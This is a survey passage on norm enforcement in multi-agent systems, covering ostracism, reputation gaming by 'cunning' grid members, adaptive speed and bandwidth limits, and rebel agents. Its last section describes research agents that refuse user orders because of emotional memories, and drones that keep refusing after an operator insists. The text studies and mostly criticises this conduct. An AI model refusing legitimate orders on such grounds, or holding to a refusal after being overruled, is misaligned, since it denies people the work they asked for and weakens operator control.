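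Suppose a network has 100 agents, one of which is a violator with ten neighbours. If the others only refuse to deal with an agent that has already wronged them, the violator can still commit 99 violations, one against each. If every agent also informs the mediators and blocks known violators in both directions, the limit is ten, one for each neighbour. A violator with more neighbours can therefore do more harm before the network shuts it out.

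These limits assume that every agent takes part, but some will avoid the effort of remembering violators. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues therefore ran 552,960 simulations with 10 to 200 agents, of which 10% to 50% were enforcers. They measured the share of a violator's possible interactions that ended in a violation. That share fell by about 18 percentage points when the proportion of enforcers rose from 10% to 50%. Refusing to offer violators as partners reduced it by 7.4 points, and refusing to give them contacts reduced it by 3.1 points.

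Informing the mediators reduced violations by only 0.3 points, and in simulations with more rounds than agents it increased them by 0.4. Some of the mediators were violators, who learned from these messages which agents were enforcers and then avoided those agents. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest informing only trusted agents, or doing so only when the network is new and few agents know one another.

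In the earlier experiments, tree-shaped networks had kept violations lowest because enforcers at the main junctions learned about most violations. Once violators could use the same positions to identify enforcers, these networks did about 13 points worse than the other shapes. An agent at a junction may also be the only link between two parts of a network, in which case it can threaten to separate them if its neighbours block it.

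### Isolating inconsistent members of a computing grid

An agent that violates norms only some of the time can keep a good enough reputation to avoid exclusion. *Detecting and Isolating Inconsistently Behaving Agents using an Intelligent Control Loop* (Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues) addresses this problem in a simulated computing grid, whose members speed up large jobs by doing parts of one another's work. A member earns a good rating when it accepts work and a bad one when it refuses or cancels. Others are more willing to work for members with a good reputation.

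"Cunning" members cooperate until their reputation is high, then refuse work until it falls to a lower limit, and then cooperate again. Their average rating always looks acceptable, so the method also measures how consistent each member's ratings are. A member whose ratings are all good or all bad has a consistency of 1, while a member with equal numbers of fully good and fully bad ratings has a consistency of 0. In the simulations, cooperative members had an average consistency of 0.9999 and cunning members had an average of 0.06.

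A program called the norm manager runs the control loop:

1. It collects the ratings and builds a graph of which members trust which others.
2. It groups members with similar positions in the graph and classifies the groups, to find out whether cunning members are present.
3. If they are, it changes the norm about accepting work. Members normally get a bad rating for refusing work from anyone with a sufficient reputation. Under the new norm, they get one only if the requester's consistency is also above 0.8.
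4. The members decide for themselves whether to keep working for the cunning ones. They still earn a good rating if they do.

The norm manager isolates cunning members by removing the penalty for refusing them, rather than by banning them. If the norm manager fails, the grid keeps running under the existing norms.

Each simulation had 100 cooperative and 50 cunning members, ran for 300,000 time steps, and was repeated 100 times. The norm manager detected the cunning members every time, after about 25,000 steps on average. Kantert and colleagues changed the norm at step 100,000 in every run to make the runs comparable. The table shows how many times faster members finished their jobs than they would have alone, averaged over the whole run.

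| | Cooperative members | Cunning members |
|---|---|---|
| No cunning members present | 11.74 | none |
| Cunning members, original norm | 5.29 | 5.23 |
| Cunning members, changed norm | 6.75 | 2.49 |

By the end of the runs with the changed norm, the cunning members were slower than they would have been alone, so they no longer gained from taking part. The average of 6.75 understates the benefit to cooperative members because it includes the time before the change. If the first third of each run went as it did under the original norm, they averaged about 7.5 afterwards. That is still well below 11.74, so the grid's recovery was either slow or incomplete.

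### Faulty members and violators who return

The consistency measure doesn't distinguish a cunning member from one with an unreliable internet connection. Both accept work at some times and fail to deliver at others, so both get mixed ratings. The ostracism mechanism has the same limitation, and Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues even propose using it to isolate broken sensors in a network.

A broken sensor can do as much harm as a hostile one, so the difference between them matters little while the aim is to limit damage. It matters when deciding which agents to readmit, because a repaired sensor should be able to return and a hostile one shouldn't. In their mechanism, exclusion has no end date and each agent decides for itself whether to readmit another. They mention that enforcers could forgive a violator after some number of rounds, with a longer wait for repeat violators, but didn't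 test this.

Other systems define in advance how a sanction ends. In *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies competing firms run by language models, each firm has a public status that can change from "penalised" to "rehabilitated", and the system gives it instructions for recovering. An experiment in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) limits exclusion to one round at a time. Members of a group of four vote anonymously, and anyone who receives at least two votes sits out the round and earns nothing. A short exclusion limits the harm from a mistaken vote, although two members acting together could still exclude a cooperative one repeatedly.

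An excluded agent may rejoin under a new name, in which case it loses only what it must give up to rejoin. If a violation gains 10 and p − q is 25%, that loss must be at least 40 to deter the violation, and honest newcomers must give up the same amount to join. Ye and Steinhardt's reputation formula has this weakness too. When k = 3, an agent with one false report has a reputation of 1/3 and could double it by rejoining as a newcomer. Their simulations didn't include this, since no agents joined later.

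Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest marking new links as "high risk". Agents would deal with a newcomer directly but wouldn't share their contacts with it until it had proved trustworthy. A returning violator could then harm only the agents that had accepted a link to it. Honest newcomers would also have few partners at first, but this seems better than a large entry fee because the restriction ends once they have shown that they comply.

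### Preventing violations instead

Regimentation avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to spend resources punishing violations, no compliant agent gets fined by mistake, and it works whether or not the agents care about penalties. The company in the purchasing experiment could program its payment system to reject uncertified vendors, which would stop Gemini 3 Flash from buying from them as reliably as it would stop the models that always complied.

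Regimentation requires a rule that the system can check before the act. A payment system can look up a certificate, but a marketplace can't regiment a ban on false product claims if it doesn't know which claims are false. Regimentation is usually the better choice when the check is reliable and the operator controls the point where the act takes place.

The main objection to regimentation is that it also prevents justified violations, as a governor would keep the car with the emergency patient from speeding. In the purchasing experiment, the certified vendors needed at least seven days to deliver, while the quickest uncertified ones needed two. A hospital that urgently needed a part might have good reason to break the rule, but regimentation would prevent that, as well as any civil disobedience.

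An override can meet much of this objection. Suppose a driver can switch off the governor by pressing a button that reports the time and place to the authority. The driver with the patient presses it and explains afterwards, and the authority waives the fine. A protester can press it publicly and pay the fine. Drivers in a hurry can press it too, but the authority learns of every case. With p at 100% and no false alarms, a fine just above 10 euros deters a driver who would gain 10, whereas the fine would have to be just above 40 if the authority caught one violation in four.

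An override is a bad idea where a single violation could do irreparable harm, since a fine afterwards wouldn't undo it.

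## Changing the rules when many agents ignore them

Fines, exclusion and regimentation all leave the rule unchanged. That makes sense when a few agents break a rule that serves its purpose. But if 700 of every 1,000 cars exceed the speed limit, the authority would have to fine most drivers and might still not achieve the limit's purpose, such as steady traffic or cleaner air. It could instead measure the traffic or the air and adjust the limit until the measurements improve.

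*Robust regulation adaptation in multi-agent systems* (Campos, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2012) uses this approach in an architecture called 2-LAMA (Two-Level Assisted Multi-Agent System Architecture). Ordinary agents pursue their own goals on the lower level. On the upper level, each assistant agent observes one group of ordinary agents, and the assistants together set limits that apply to everyone. The assistants measure only how well the system is doing, and don't look for violators or punish anybody. Campos and colleagues argue that this takes fewer resources than checking every action of every agent.

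### Two limits in a file-sharing network

The test system is a simulated file-sharing network of 12 computers, called peers, and three assistants. One peer starts with a file, and the goal is to get it to the other 11 as quickly as possible. Peers with the same internet provider form a group with its own assistant. Because the peers share connections, too many transfers at once can saturate the network and slow everyone down. Two norms are meant to prevent this:

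- IF a peer is sending or receiving, THEN PROHIBITION: using more than a set percentage of its bandwidth, which is the capacity of its connection.
- IF a peer is sending, THEN PROHIBITION: sending to more than a set number of peers at once.

The assistants can change the two numbers but not the rest of the wording. The best numbers depend on how far the file has spread, and nobody knows them in advance. The total time is unknown until the last peer has the file, and by then the assistants have changed the limits many times and can't easily tell which changes helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Campos and colleagues deal with it through case-based reasoning, in which an assistant looks for limits that worked in similar situations and scores each new attempt soon after making it.

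### How an assistant chooses the limits

Every 50 time steps, each assistant describes the current situation with seven numbers. Two are the share of peers that have the file and the share still waiting for it. The other five measure bandwidth: how much belongs to peers with the file, to peers without it, to peers now sending and to peers now receiving, and how much the downloads are using. A stored case contains these seven numbers, the two limits that applied, and a goodness score from 0 to 1 for how well the limits worked.

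**Retrieve.** The assistant compares the new situation with each stored one:

similarity = 1 − √( Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of feature i in the two situations and wᵢ is its weight. Campos and colleagues calculated the weights from cases collected in a preliminary test. The assistant takes the most similar cases and ignores any with a similarity below 0.65.

An assistant starts with no cases. When it finds nothing similar enough, it uses a rule written by the designers and meant to match sending capacity to receiving capacity. It soon stops needing this rule. The assistants collected about 170 cases on average, and only 1.3% of them came from the rule.

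**Reuse.** The assistant averages the limits from the retrieved cases, giving more weight to cases with higher goodness. Suppose it retrieves these three:

| Case | Peers served at once | Bandwidth | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60% | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 90% | 0.4 |
| C | 5 | 90% | 0.2 |

The sending limit is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 4.4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.9, so the assistant proposes 3 peers. The bandwidth limit is (60 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 72%. A plain average would have given limits of 4 peers and 80%, but case A worked much better than the others, so its lower limits get more weight. If the retrieved cases disagree too much about the sending limit, the assistant uses the designers' rule instead.

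This average isn't weighted by similarity, so a case just above the 0.65 threshold counts as much as an almost identical one with the same goodness. An average also can't go beyond the values it combines, so averaging never produces a limit looser than the loosest one retrieved, even if a looser one would work better. The assistant can propose a limit outside that range only by using the designers' rule.

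The assistants vote by sending their proposals to one another, and the most common value for each limit wins. An assistant casts a blank vote if nobody in its own group is waiting for the file but peers in other groups are, which leaves the decision to those groups. If there is a tie, the limit doesn't change.

Ties could be frequent. If the three assistants propose bandwidth limits of 72%, 70% and 65%, no value has more than one vote and nothing changes, even though all three may want a lower limit. Rounding the votes would make ties less frequent, and taking the median would eliminate the problem.

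**Revise.** After another 50 steps, the assistant scores the limits that the vote produced:

goodness = (actual progress − worst possible progress) / (best possible progress − worst possible progress).

Progress here means the increase in the share of peers that have the file. Suppose five more peers could have got the file with every connection at full capacity, and none would have got it with all transfers cancelled. If three more peers got it, the goodness is 3/5 = 0.6.

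**Retain.** The assistant stores a new case if the solution came from several old cases or from the designers' rule. If it came from a single old case, the assistant only updates that case's goodness score, giving the new result a weight of 0.1. For example, if a case has a score of 0.9 and the new result is 0.6, its score becomes 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87. One unlucky result therefore can't ruin a good case, but a case that scored well by luck takes about seven ordinary results to lose half of its undeserved advantage.

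### How much faster the network became

Campos and colleagues compared three versions of the network. The first used a simplified form of BitTorrent, a common file-sharing protocol, with no assistants. The second had assistants that suggested which peers should contact one another, but kept fixed limits of three simultaneous transfers and 100% of bandwidth. In the third, the assistants also adapted the limits. Before each test of the third version, the assistants learned from runs in which the file started at each of the 11 other peers.

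| Version | Mean time to reach all peers | Network cost |
|---|---|---|
| BitTorrent | 986.2 | 206,592 |
| Assistants, fixed limits | 793.1 | 338,448 |
| Assistants, adapted limits | 732.6 | 348,400 |

Adaptation was 26% faster than BitTorrent, but the assistants achieved about three quarters of that gain with fixed limits, through other actions such as telling peers which sources to use. Adapting the limits reduced the time by a further 7.6%.

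Adapted limits produced 69% more network traffic than BitTorrent, measured by the length of each message and the number of connections it crosses. Most of the extra traffic came from peers that began downloading from one source and switched when they found a faster one. This is acceptable if time is the only goal, but an operator that pays for traffic might prefer BitTorrent.

Campos and colleagues found that the differences in time were statistically significant at the 99% level. However, the version with fixed limits has no randomness, so they ran it only once for each of the 12 starting positions and copied each result 50 times to match the other versions. They therefore tested 12 results as if they were 600, which overstates how certain the comparison is.

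### Adding violators

To find out whether the method still works when peers ignore the limits, Campos and colleagues gave the simulation two settings. One is the share of agents that are violators. The other is the degree of violation, d, which determines how far each violator exceeds a limit:

violator's own limit = official limit × (1 + d).

If the highway limit is 100 km/h, a violator with a degree of 0.2 is willing to drive at 100 × 1.2 = 120 km/h, and one with a degree of 0.9 at 190 km/h. These are the speeds they choose if nothing stops them, but a traffic jam may still hold them to 30 km/h. For a norm that sets a minimum, the degree is subtracted from 1 instead of added to it.

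In the file-sharing network, 30%, 70% or all of the peers were violators, with a degree of 0.3, 0.7 or 1. At a degree of 1, a peer told to serve at most three others would serve up to six. When only some peers were violators, the tests used ten different selections of violators. The adaptive version had 38,400 test runs, including those without violators.

The file generally spread more slowly as violations increased. At the highest degree of violation, the slowdown was at most 16% with adapted limits and 24% with fixed ones. If each percentage is relative to the same version without violators, the worst times were about 850 and 983. The second figure is almost the same as BitTorrent's 986.2, so fixed limits lost nearly all their advantage, although Campos and colleagues describe both versions as clearly faster than BitTorrent. (They give BitTorrent's time as 968.2 when discussing these runs,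 which would make it slightly faster than fixed limits at their worst.)

The two versions also differed in which norms violators could break. With fixed limits, nobody could break the bandwidth norm, because a peer can't use more than 100% of its bandwidth. With adapted limits below 100%, violators could break both norms, but the adaptive version still slowed down less.

### Why it helped when everyone broke the limits

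Surprisingly, performance improved again when every peer violated the limits completely. Campos and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the assistants respond to how fast the file is spreading, not to the number of violations, so more violations don't necessarily lead to worse limits. The second is that once a connection is saturated, further attempts to use it can't saturate it more. They add that the assistants happened to regulate some situations better than others.

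Uniform violation may also be easier to correct than mixed violation. If every peer doubles its limit, a network with a stated limit of two behaves like an obedient network with a limit of four. The assistants can learn that "2" works well without knowing that anyone is violating the norm. If only half the peers double the limit, the actual limits are a mixture of twos and fours, and no single number will give every peer the right limit. This would explain an improvement only in the adaptive version, since fixed limits can't compensate for violations.

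A mixture of limits can occasionally help, however. Campos and colleagues point out that the sending limit has to be a whole number, so the assistants can't choose a value between 3 and 4. If some peers serve three others and some serve four, the network behaves as though the limit were in between, which may work better than either. A lower limit also doesn't always reduce saturation. A peer with a fast connection that serves only a few slow peers may saturate their connections, whereas serving more of them would spread the load.

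### Who bears the cost of a stricter limit

When many peers were violators, the assistants set stricter limits. Campos and colleagues present this as a strength, because the system offsets violations without having to find the violators. But compliant peers also have to follow the stricter limits.

The size of this burden depends on how violators react to a new limit. In the simulation, they always exceed the limit by the same percentage, so they slow down whenever it falls. Real drivers may instead have a preferred speed that they keep to whatever the limit is.

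Suppose the highway authority wants an average speed of 100 km/h to keep emissions down, and everyone drives as fast as they are willing to. The table shows the limit the authority would have to set for two kinds of violator.

| Share of violators | If violators exceed any limit by 20% | If violators always drive at 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94 km/h | 91 km/h |
| 70% | 88 km/h | 53 km/h |

If 70% of drivers are violators of the first kind, compliant drivers have to slow down by only 12 km/h, and the violators slow down to about 105. With the same share of the second kind, the violators keep driving at 120 while everyone else has to drive at 53, which is also dangerous. If more than five sixths of drivers always did 120, no limit would bring the average down to 100.

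A stricter limit also makes violation more attractive. In the second case, a driver who stops complying goes from 53 to 120 and, without a fine, loses nothing. Each driver who switches forces the limit lower for the rest, which gives them more reason to switch too. The simulation couldn't produce this spiral because each peer was either a violator or compliant for the whole run. Campos and colleagues say that their violators don't reason about their own benefit, and that the stricter limits may result from giving all the violators the same kind of behaviour. They add that mixed populations remain to be studied.

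The claim of robustness is therefore narrow. In a network of 12 peers, adapted limits handled violators better than fixed limits did, but these violators made no plans and reacted predictably to every change. File sharing is also a favourable setting, since every peer wants the file and benefits if the network doesn't saturate. The published results give the time until everyone has the file, but not how long compliant peers waited compared with violators.

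Frequent changes would also cause problems on a road. A program can receive a new limit every 50 steps, but a driver might miss the latest sign and break the new limit while trying to obey the old one.

### When the rule should be looser

When many agents violate a rule, it is sometimes better to relax it than to make it stricter. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* distinguishes strengthening a set of norms, which leaves agents fewer permitted behaviours, from relaxing it, which gives them more. If most drivers ignore a speed limit because it was set for roadworks that ended last year, the authority should relax it. Some people may protest openly, but quiet violations are also evidence that the limit should change.

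To decide which option to take, the authority needs to know both whether drivers obey the limit and whether the goals for the road are being met.

| | Goals met | Goals missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Most drivers obey** | Keep the limit | The limit is probably wrong or irrelevant |
| **Most drivers don't obey** | The limit may be unnecessary | Either the limit is wrong or enforcement is too weak |

The assistants in 2-LAMA can tell only which column they are in. They may still relax a limit if looser limits worked better in similar situations, but they can't distinguish a bad limit from a good one that everybody ignores. To tell them apart, the authority also has to record violations and compare the results when drivers obey the limit with the results when they don't.

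### Adjusting the fine

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, make this comparison and then change the fine but not the limit. Their example is a simulated ring road where the goals are short journeys and few stationary cars. The program learns how often the road meets both goals when drivers obey the limit and when they break it. It learns this separately for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle in the road.

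Suppose that in heavy traffic the road meets its goals 90% of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 50% of the time when they don't. With a fine of 1, half of them speed, so the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. The authority wants 80%. Cutting the share of drivers who speed by one percentage point raises the overall rate by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points, so that share has to fall by 25 points, from 50% to 25%.

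The program then has to find a fine that produces this change. The method assumes that drivers' willingness to pay is known. In the simulation, three types of driver like to drive fast. One will pay a fine of up to 2 to do so, another will pay up to 1, and the third won't pay anything. A fourth type prefers to drive slowly. If the four types are equally common, at most 75% of drivers speed when there is no fine, 50% with a fine of 1, 25% with a fine of 2 and none with a fine of 3. The program would therefore raise the fine from 1 to 2. The actual shares may be lower because heavy traffic can prevent drivers from speeding even when they are willing to pay the fine.

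Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two versions of the program. The simpler one determines only whether more or less obedience would help, then moves to the nearest untried fine in that direction. The other also estimates how large the change should be, as in the calculation above. With four possible fines in each of four traffic situations, there were 256 combinations. Averaged over six scenarios, the simpler version took 14.7 steps to find a satisfactory combination, and the more precise one took 5.0. Three searches that did not use what the program had learned took between 31 and 209 steps.

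The simpler version did worse than two of the three uninformed searches in two scenarios, both with a speed limit of 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h). In the harder of the two, where most drivers were cautious, only 10 of the 256 combinations were satisfactory. They required between 9% and 17% of drivers to break the limit when traffic was light and there was an obstacle. In such a case, knowing only whether obedience is too high or too low isn't enough, because the program can easily overshoot.

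That scenario also shows that perfect obedience can be the wrong target. But a road that works only if about one driver in eight breaks the speed limit probably has a bad limit. This program can't change the limit, so it lowers the fine until enough drivers break it. The drivers most willing to pay the fine then go faster, while everyone else stays at 11 km/h. Raising the limit would be fairer and would leave less to chance.

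The method also needs more information than 2-LAMA does. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that the monitor detects every violation and that the authority knows drivers' preferences. With the imperfect monitors discussed earlier, the program would learn the effects of detected violations, which may differ from those of all violations. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest combining their method with norms adapted to what a monitor can detect.

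### Rewriting the rule from recorded journeys

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) changes the rule itself without needing to know anybody's preferences. The method starts from records of what agents did, such as each car's position and speed on the highway. A separate evaluator, which can be a person or a program, labels each record good or bad for the system's goals. In the paper's traffic simulation, the labels depended on a car's emissions and travel time, which no norm could sensibly prescribe because drivers don't control them directly.

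They then treat a norm as a way of sorting the records, which should prohibit the bad journeys and permit the good ones. If a norm misclassifies some journeys, the program generates changes to its condition, the behaviour it forbids or its deadline, and chooses the revision that sorts the records best. For example, a norm might forbid driving above 70 km/h from the second kilometre of the highway until the seventh. If the records show that fast driving does harm only between the fourth and the seventh, a later starting point would permit more harmless journeys.

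This lets the authority count part of the burden of a strict rule. Suppose it has records of 1,000 journeys, 200 of them harmful, and is considering two limits.

| | Limit of 100 | Limit of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful journeys prohibited | 150 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Harmless journeys prohibited | 120 of 800 | 300 of 800 |
| Journeys sorted correctly | 83% | 69% |

The stricter limit prohibits 40 more harmful journeys, but also 180 more harmless ones. By this measure, the authority should keep the limit at 100. The goodness score in 2-LAMA has no term for needless restrictions, so they affect the score only when they slow the whole network down.

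The measure treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which won't suit every authority. If a harmful journey did five times as much damage as a needless prohibition, the limit of 90 would be slightly better, with a weighted total of 5 × 10 + 300 = 350 compared with 5 × 50 + 120 = 370. The measure also counts who would be breaking the rule, not who would obey it, so it doesn't account for compliant drivers slowing down while others carry on as before.

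In the simulation, the revised norms sorted journeys significantly more accurately than the original ones. This does not show that the revised norms would improve traffic, because the records cover how drivers behaved under the original norms, and drivers may behave differently under the revised ones. Dell'Anna and colleagues also label each journey separately and leave labelling groups of journeys for later work. A traffic jam often results from many cars that would each have been harmless alone, so a method that judges cars one by one may not find a rule that prevents it.

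*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding a norm that sorts every record correctly is NP-complete, whether this means writing a new norm or revising an existing one. No known method can solve every large instance of the problem in a reasonable time, so Dell'Anna and colleagues use a faster method that looks for a better norm but is not guaranteed to find the best one.

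These methods mostly adjust existing rules. Campos and colleagues say that 2-LAMA can effectively add or remove norms, because setting a limit to its most extreme value is the same as having no limit. But an authority that has only regulated speed can't create a rule about the gaps between cars this way, since there is no gap limit for the assistants to adjust.

*An Adaptive Regulation Management System for NMAS* (Yan, 2026) addresses this gap. Yan observes that existing methods mainly respond to changes in a system's circumstances, such as heavier traffic. She also considers changes in what the system has to do and how well it has to do it. In her example, new operations and workstations have to be added to the representation of the regulations. Adjusting an old limit would not achieve this, because the old rules have no way to refer to a workstation added after they were written.

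## How perception and memory can lead an agent to refuse

An authority can judge a violation only from what its monitors record and what the agent tells it. Researchers who design rebel agents, by contrast, decide what would make an agent refuse an order. In one early design, refusal depends on what the agent notices along the way and what that reminds it of. Two copies of the same program could therefore receive the same order on the same road and behave differently.

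### When an order conflicts with the agent's motivation

The design builds on goal-driven autonomy, a method that lets an agent change its own goals. The agent looks for a discrepancy between the world state it expected and the one it observes, works out what may have caused it, formulates new goals and selects one to pursue. For example, a delivery robot that finds its corridor blocked may conclude that a door has jammed and adopt the goal of getting it opened.

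In 2014, Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila added the motivation discrepancy, which can arise even when everything goes as expected. *Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative*, by Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha, summarises it as a conflict between the agent's motivation and its current goal, current plan or observed state. Suppose the strongest motivation of a knight in a computer game is to protect his brother. If the player orders him to kill his brother, his motivation conflicts with the goal. If the player orders him to capture a castle by using his brother as bait, it conflicts with the plan. If he sees his brother in chains on the way to the castle, it conflicts with the observed state, even if the goal and plan are harmless.

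Only a strong enough conflict can lead the agent to generate a new goal that protects its motivation, such as freeing the brother. The point at which this happens is the rebellion threshold. Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, illustrate it with one line of code that makes an agent rebel when its discontent exceeds 5. They also suggest triggers such as a single event serious enough to cause immediate refusal, or a prediction about what will happen if the agent carries on.

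Coman and Muñoz-Avila wanted to make characters believable. Players would hardly believe in a knight who walked past his captive brother because the player had ordered him to go to the castle.

### Seeing the whole scene or its details

To refuse for such reasons, an agent has to notice the things that matter to it. *Case-based Local and Global Percept Processing for Rebel Agents* (Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila, 2015) proposes a way to do this in eBotworks, a simulation platform whose users command agents through a chat window. An eBotworks agent normally perceives everything around it, accurately and at once, so two agents in the same place would always have the same view. The proposal therefore adds filters loosely modelled on human perception.

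One filter controls the order in which the agent processes a scene. An agent with global-first perception starts with the whole scene and adds details later, so at a roadworks site it would register a lane lined with traffic cones. An agent with local-first perception starts with the details and may never perceive the whole, so at the same site it might register only that something is orange.

Mood, a value the program stores as neutral, positive or negative, determines which kind of perception the agent uses. A neutral or positive mood leads to global-first perception, and a negative mood leads to local-first perception. A scene that matches an emotional memory also changes the mood, so what the agent sees first can affect how it sees the next thing.

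Coman and colleagues take this link from psychology, where the evidence is more complicated than their rule. They cite work associating happiness with attention to the whole and sadness or stress with attention to details, but also findings that strong motivation can focus people on details and that some cultures favour details in general. Psychologists no longer think that everyone always sees the whole first. These complications matter little for a game character, which only has to behave plausibly, but they would matter a lot if somebody used the design to predict how people behave.

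### The box and the traffic cones

Coman and colleagues describe three scenarios on the same map. In each, a user orders the agent to go to a target location, and on the way the agent passes a box and then a driving course lined with traffic cones. The agent likes driving through such courses. The scenarios differ only in what the box reminds the agent of.

| What the box recalls | Mood after the box | What the agent perceives at the course | Result |
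|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | neutral | the whole course, which it likes | slightly positive mood, carries on |
| Something good | positive | the whole course | mood stays positive, carries on |
| Something bad | negative | mainly the colour of the cones, which resembles the box | recalls a sad event such as a collision, refuses |

The agent refuses only after its mood drops twice. The bad memory of the box makes the agent's mood negative, so it focuses on the colour of the cones instead of the course it would otherwise have liked. The colour then reminds the agent of the sad event, and this second drop in mood takes it past the rebellion threshold.

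The order of events can therefore determine whether an agent refuses, even if its memories and the things it sees are the same. Suppose the agent's mood starts at 0 and it refuses at −5 or below. The box lowers its mood by 3 and the colour of the cones lowers it by 4, while the course as a whole raises it by 1. If the agent passes the box first, its mood falls to −3 and then to −7 at the cones, so it refuses. If it passes the course first, its mood is still neutral, so it perceives the whole course. Its mood rises to 1, then falls to −2 at the box, and it carries on.

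The design also needs a rule for how moods fade. Without one, one unpleasant encounter with a box could keep the agent focused on details for the rest of the journey, and each unpleasant reminder would make it more likely to notice another. In the scenario that ends in refusal, the agent reaches the cones soon after the box, but the proposal doesn't cover what would happen if it reached them an hour later.

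The refusal also has little to do with the order. Nothing is wrong with the target location, and the route isn't dangerous. If the agent had to defend itself under the enforcement policy that Slavkovik and colleagues describe, it could explain its refusal but not justify it. That is acceptable in a story, where characters often act on bad memories, but an owner would be less tolerant of it in a delivery robot.

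### Storing emotional memories as cases

The agent needs to recognise when a scene resembles something in its past. Earlier work by Gomes, Martinho and Paiva (2011) used map coordinates, so an agent remembered an event when it returned to the exact spot. Coordinates are easy to compare, but people respond to how a place looks, sounds and smells. Suppose a car had a collision beside roadworks at kilometre 12 of a highway, and the roadworks have since moved to kilometre 30. Using coordinates, the car would remember the collision at kilometre 12 but not when it reaches the roadworks at kilometre 30.

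Coman and colleagues therefore compare the contents of scenes, using case-based reasoning. Each case pairs a past percept with the emotion attached to it. The percept can be a whole scene, a group of objects or a single object. The emotion can be as simple as "joy" or a mixture of several at different strengths. When the agent perceives something new, it retrieves the most similar past percept, and the emotion stored with it affects the agent's mood.

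The proposal represents a scene as a hierarchy, with the whole driving course at the top, the rows of cones below it, and the individual cones below them. To compare scenes, Coman and colleagues want to adapt an existing method for measuring similarity between objects at different levels of a hierarchy. The agent would compare whole scenes when its perception is global-first and details when it is local-first.

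This is harder than it sounds. Suppose the agent has two memories and now sees another course lined with orange cones.

| Stored memory | Emotion | Similarity of the whole scene | Similarity of colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course lined with orange cones | joy | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Orange box | sadness | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Comparing whole scenes retrieves the happy memory, as intended. But comparing colours retrieves it too, because the cones in that memory are also orange. To produce the refusal, the program has to attach the joy to the course as a whole and the sadness to the box or its colour, and then, when the agent is in a bad mood, consider only the emotions attached to details. The case structure allows this, but the proposal doesn't state that rule.

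Coman and colleagues suggest that each case could be simplified to a collection of objects, without their relative positions. This causes another problem, because twenty cones lining a course and twenty cones stacked in a yard would then count as the same scene, although the agent is supposed to like driving through only one of them.

### Where the emotions come from

An agent could generate its own emotions if its designers gave it a personality, or general rules about how people react to events. Both take a lot of work, so Coman and colleagues propose asking users to supply the emotions instead. For example, a user might type "sad" while the agent is facing a box, and the agent stores a snapshot of the scene with that emotion. If the user clicks on an object first, the agent links the emotion to that object alone. A memory can therefore attach to something incidental, such as a cup that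 was on the table during an argument.

Different users would produce agents with different "emotional baggage", and a user could play a role instead of reacting honestly. The agent would also display messages about its mood and the objects it was focusing on, so that observers could understand why it acted as it did. Coman and colleagues suggest that users might later label the meaning of a scene as well. An agent that had learned to associate quarrels with stress could then react to a quarrel between different people in a different room.

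Typing "sad" is simple, but the rebellion threshold requires a measure of how strong the sadness is, which the word alone doesn't provide. The program would have to give every sad memory the same value or ask the user for a number.

The agent's "own" motivation also comes from whoever typed the labels. The agent avoids the box because somebody told it the box was sad, not because of anything that happened there. This hardly matters in a game, but on a shared system, anyone with access to the chat window could give the agent a reason to refuse somebody else's orders.

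### What researchers built afterwards

The 2015 paper proposes a way to create believable characters. Coman and colleagues were still developing the prototype and reported no evaluation. They didn't run the three scenarios or ask anyone whether the characters seemed more believable. A useful test would show people the same character with and without the emotional memories. It would also include a version that refuses at random, since viewers may find any occasional refusal lifelike.

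This emotional version seems never to have been implemented. Aha and Coman later called its setting limiting and proposed a more general framework, with emotion as only one possible cause of refusal. Two years later, Amos-Binks and colleagues wrote that rebel agents still lacked working computational models. They offered formal definitions of betrayal, revenge and justice for characters in interactive stories. In their example, a prisoner called Smith helps a warden embezzle money in return for a trial that could clear his name. When the warden denies him the trial, Smith can no longer reach his goal, so he drops it and either sabotages the accounts or reports the warden. He changes course because his plan has failed rather than because a scene resembles a bad memory.

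In *The Ideal Rebellion*, Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues built a rebel agent and tested it in simulation, but the agent doesn't consider emotion. Operators send drones to spray herbicide on invasive plants, and a drone can refuse if the spray would also hit an endangered plant. The operator then accepts the refusal or insists, in which case the drone gives in or persists. The program chooses both the operator's response and the drone's at random, with weighted probabilities.

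Perception and memory still affect whether these drones refuse. If one drone can't see an endangered plant near its target but another can, the second drone can warn the first, which may then refuse. Each drone also stores how a dispute ended. If it gave in, it won't refuse that goal again, and if it persisted, it will refuse the goal automatically from then on. Two drones with the same order and the same view may respond differently because of an earlier dispute.

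More recently, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) studied planning agents that rebel when the situation conflicts with a built-in directive such as "avoid any red zone". Rebellion still involves a discrepancy, but the designers' rules take the place of emotional memories.

### What an observer can predict

Aha and Coman argue that refusal usually begins with a difference in information between the agent and whoever gives the order. Sometimes the agent has seen something that the other party could have seen too, such as an endangered plant. Other times the information is private to the agent, such as its motivation or its memories of past events. Better cameras help an observer only when the missing information is outside the agent.

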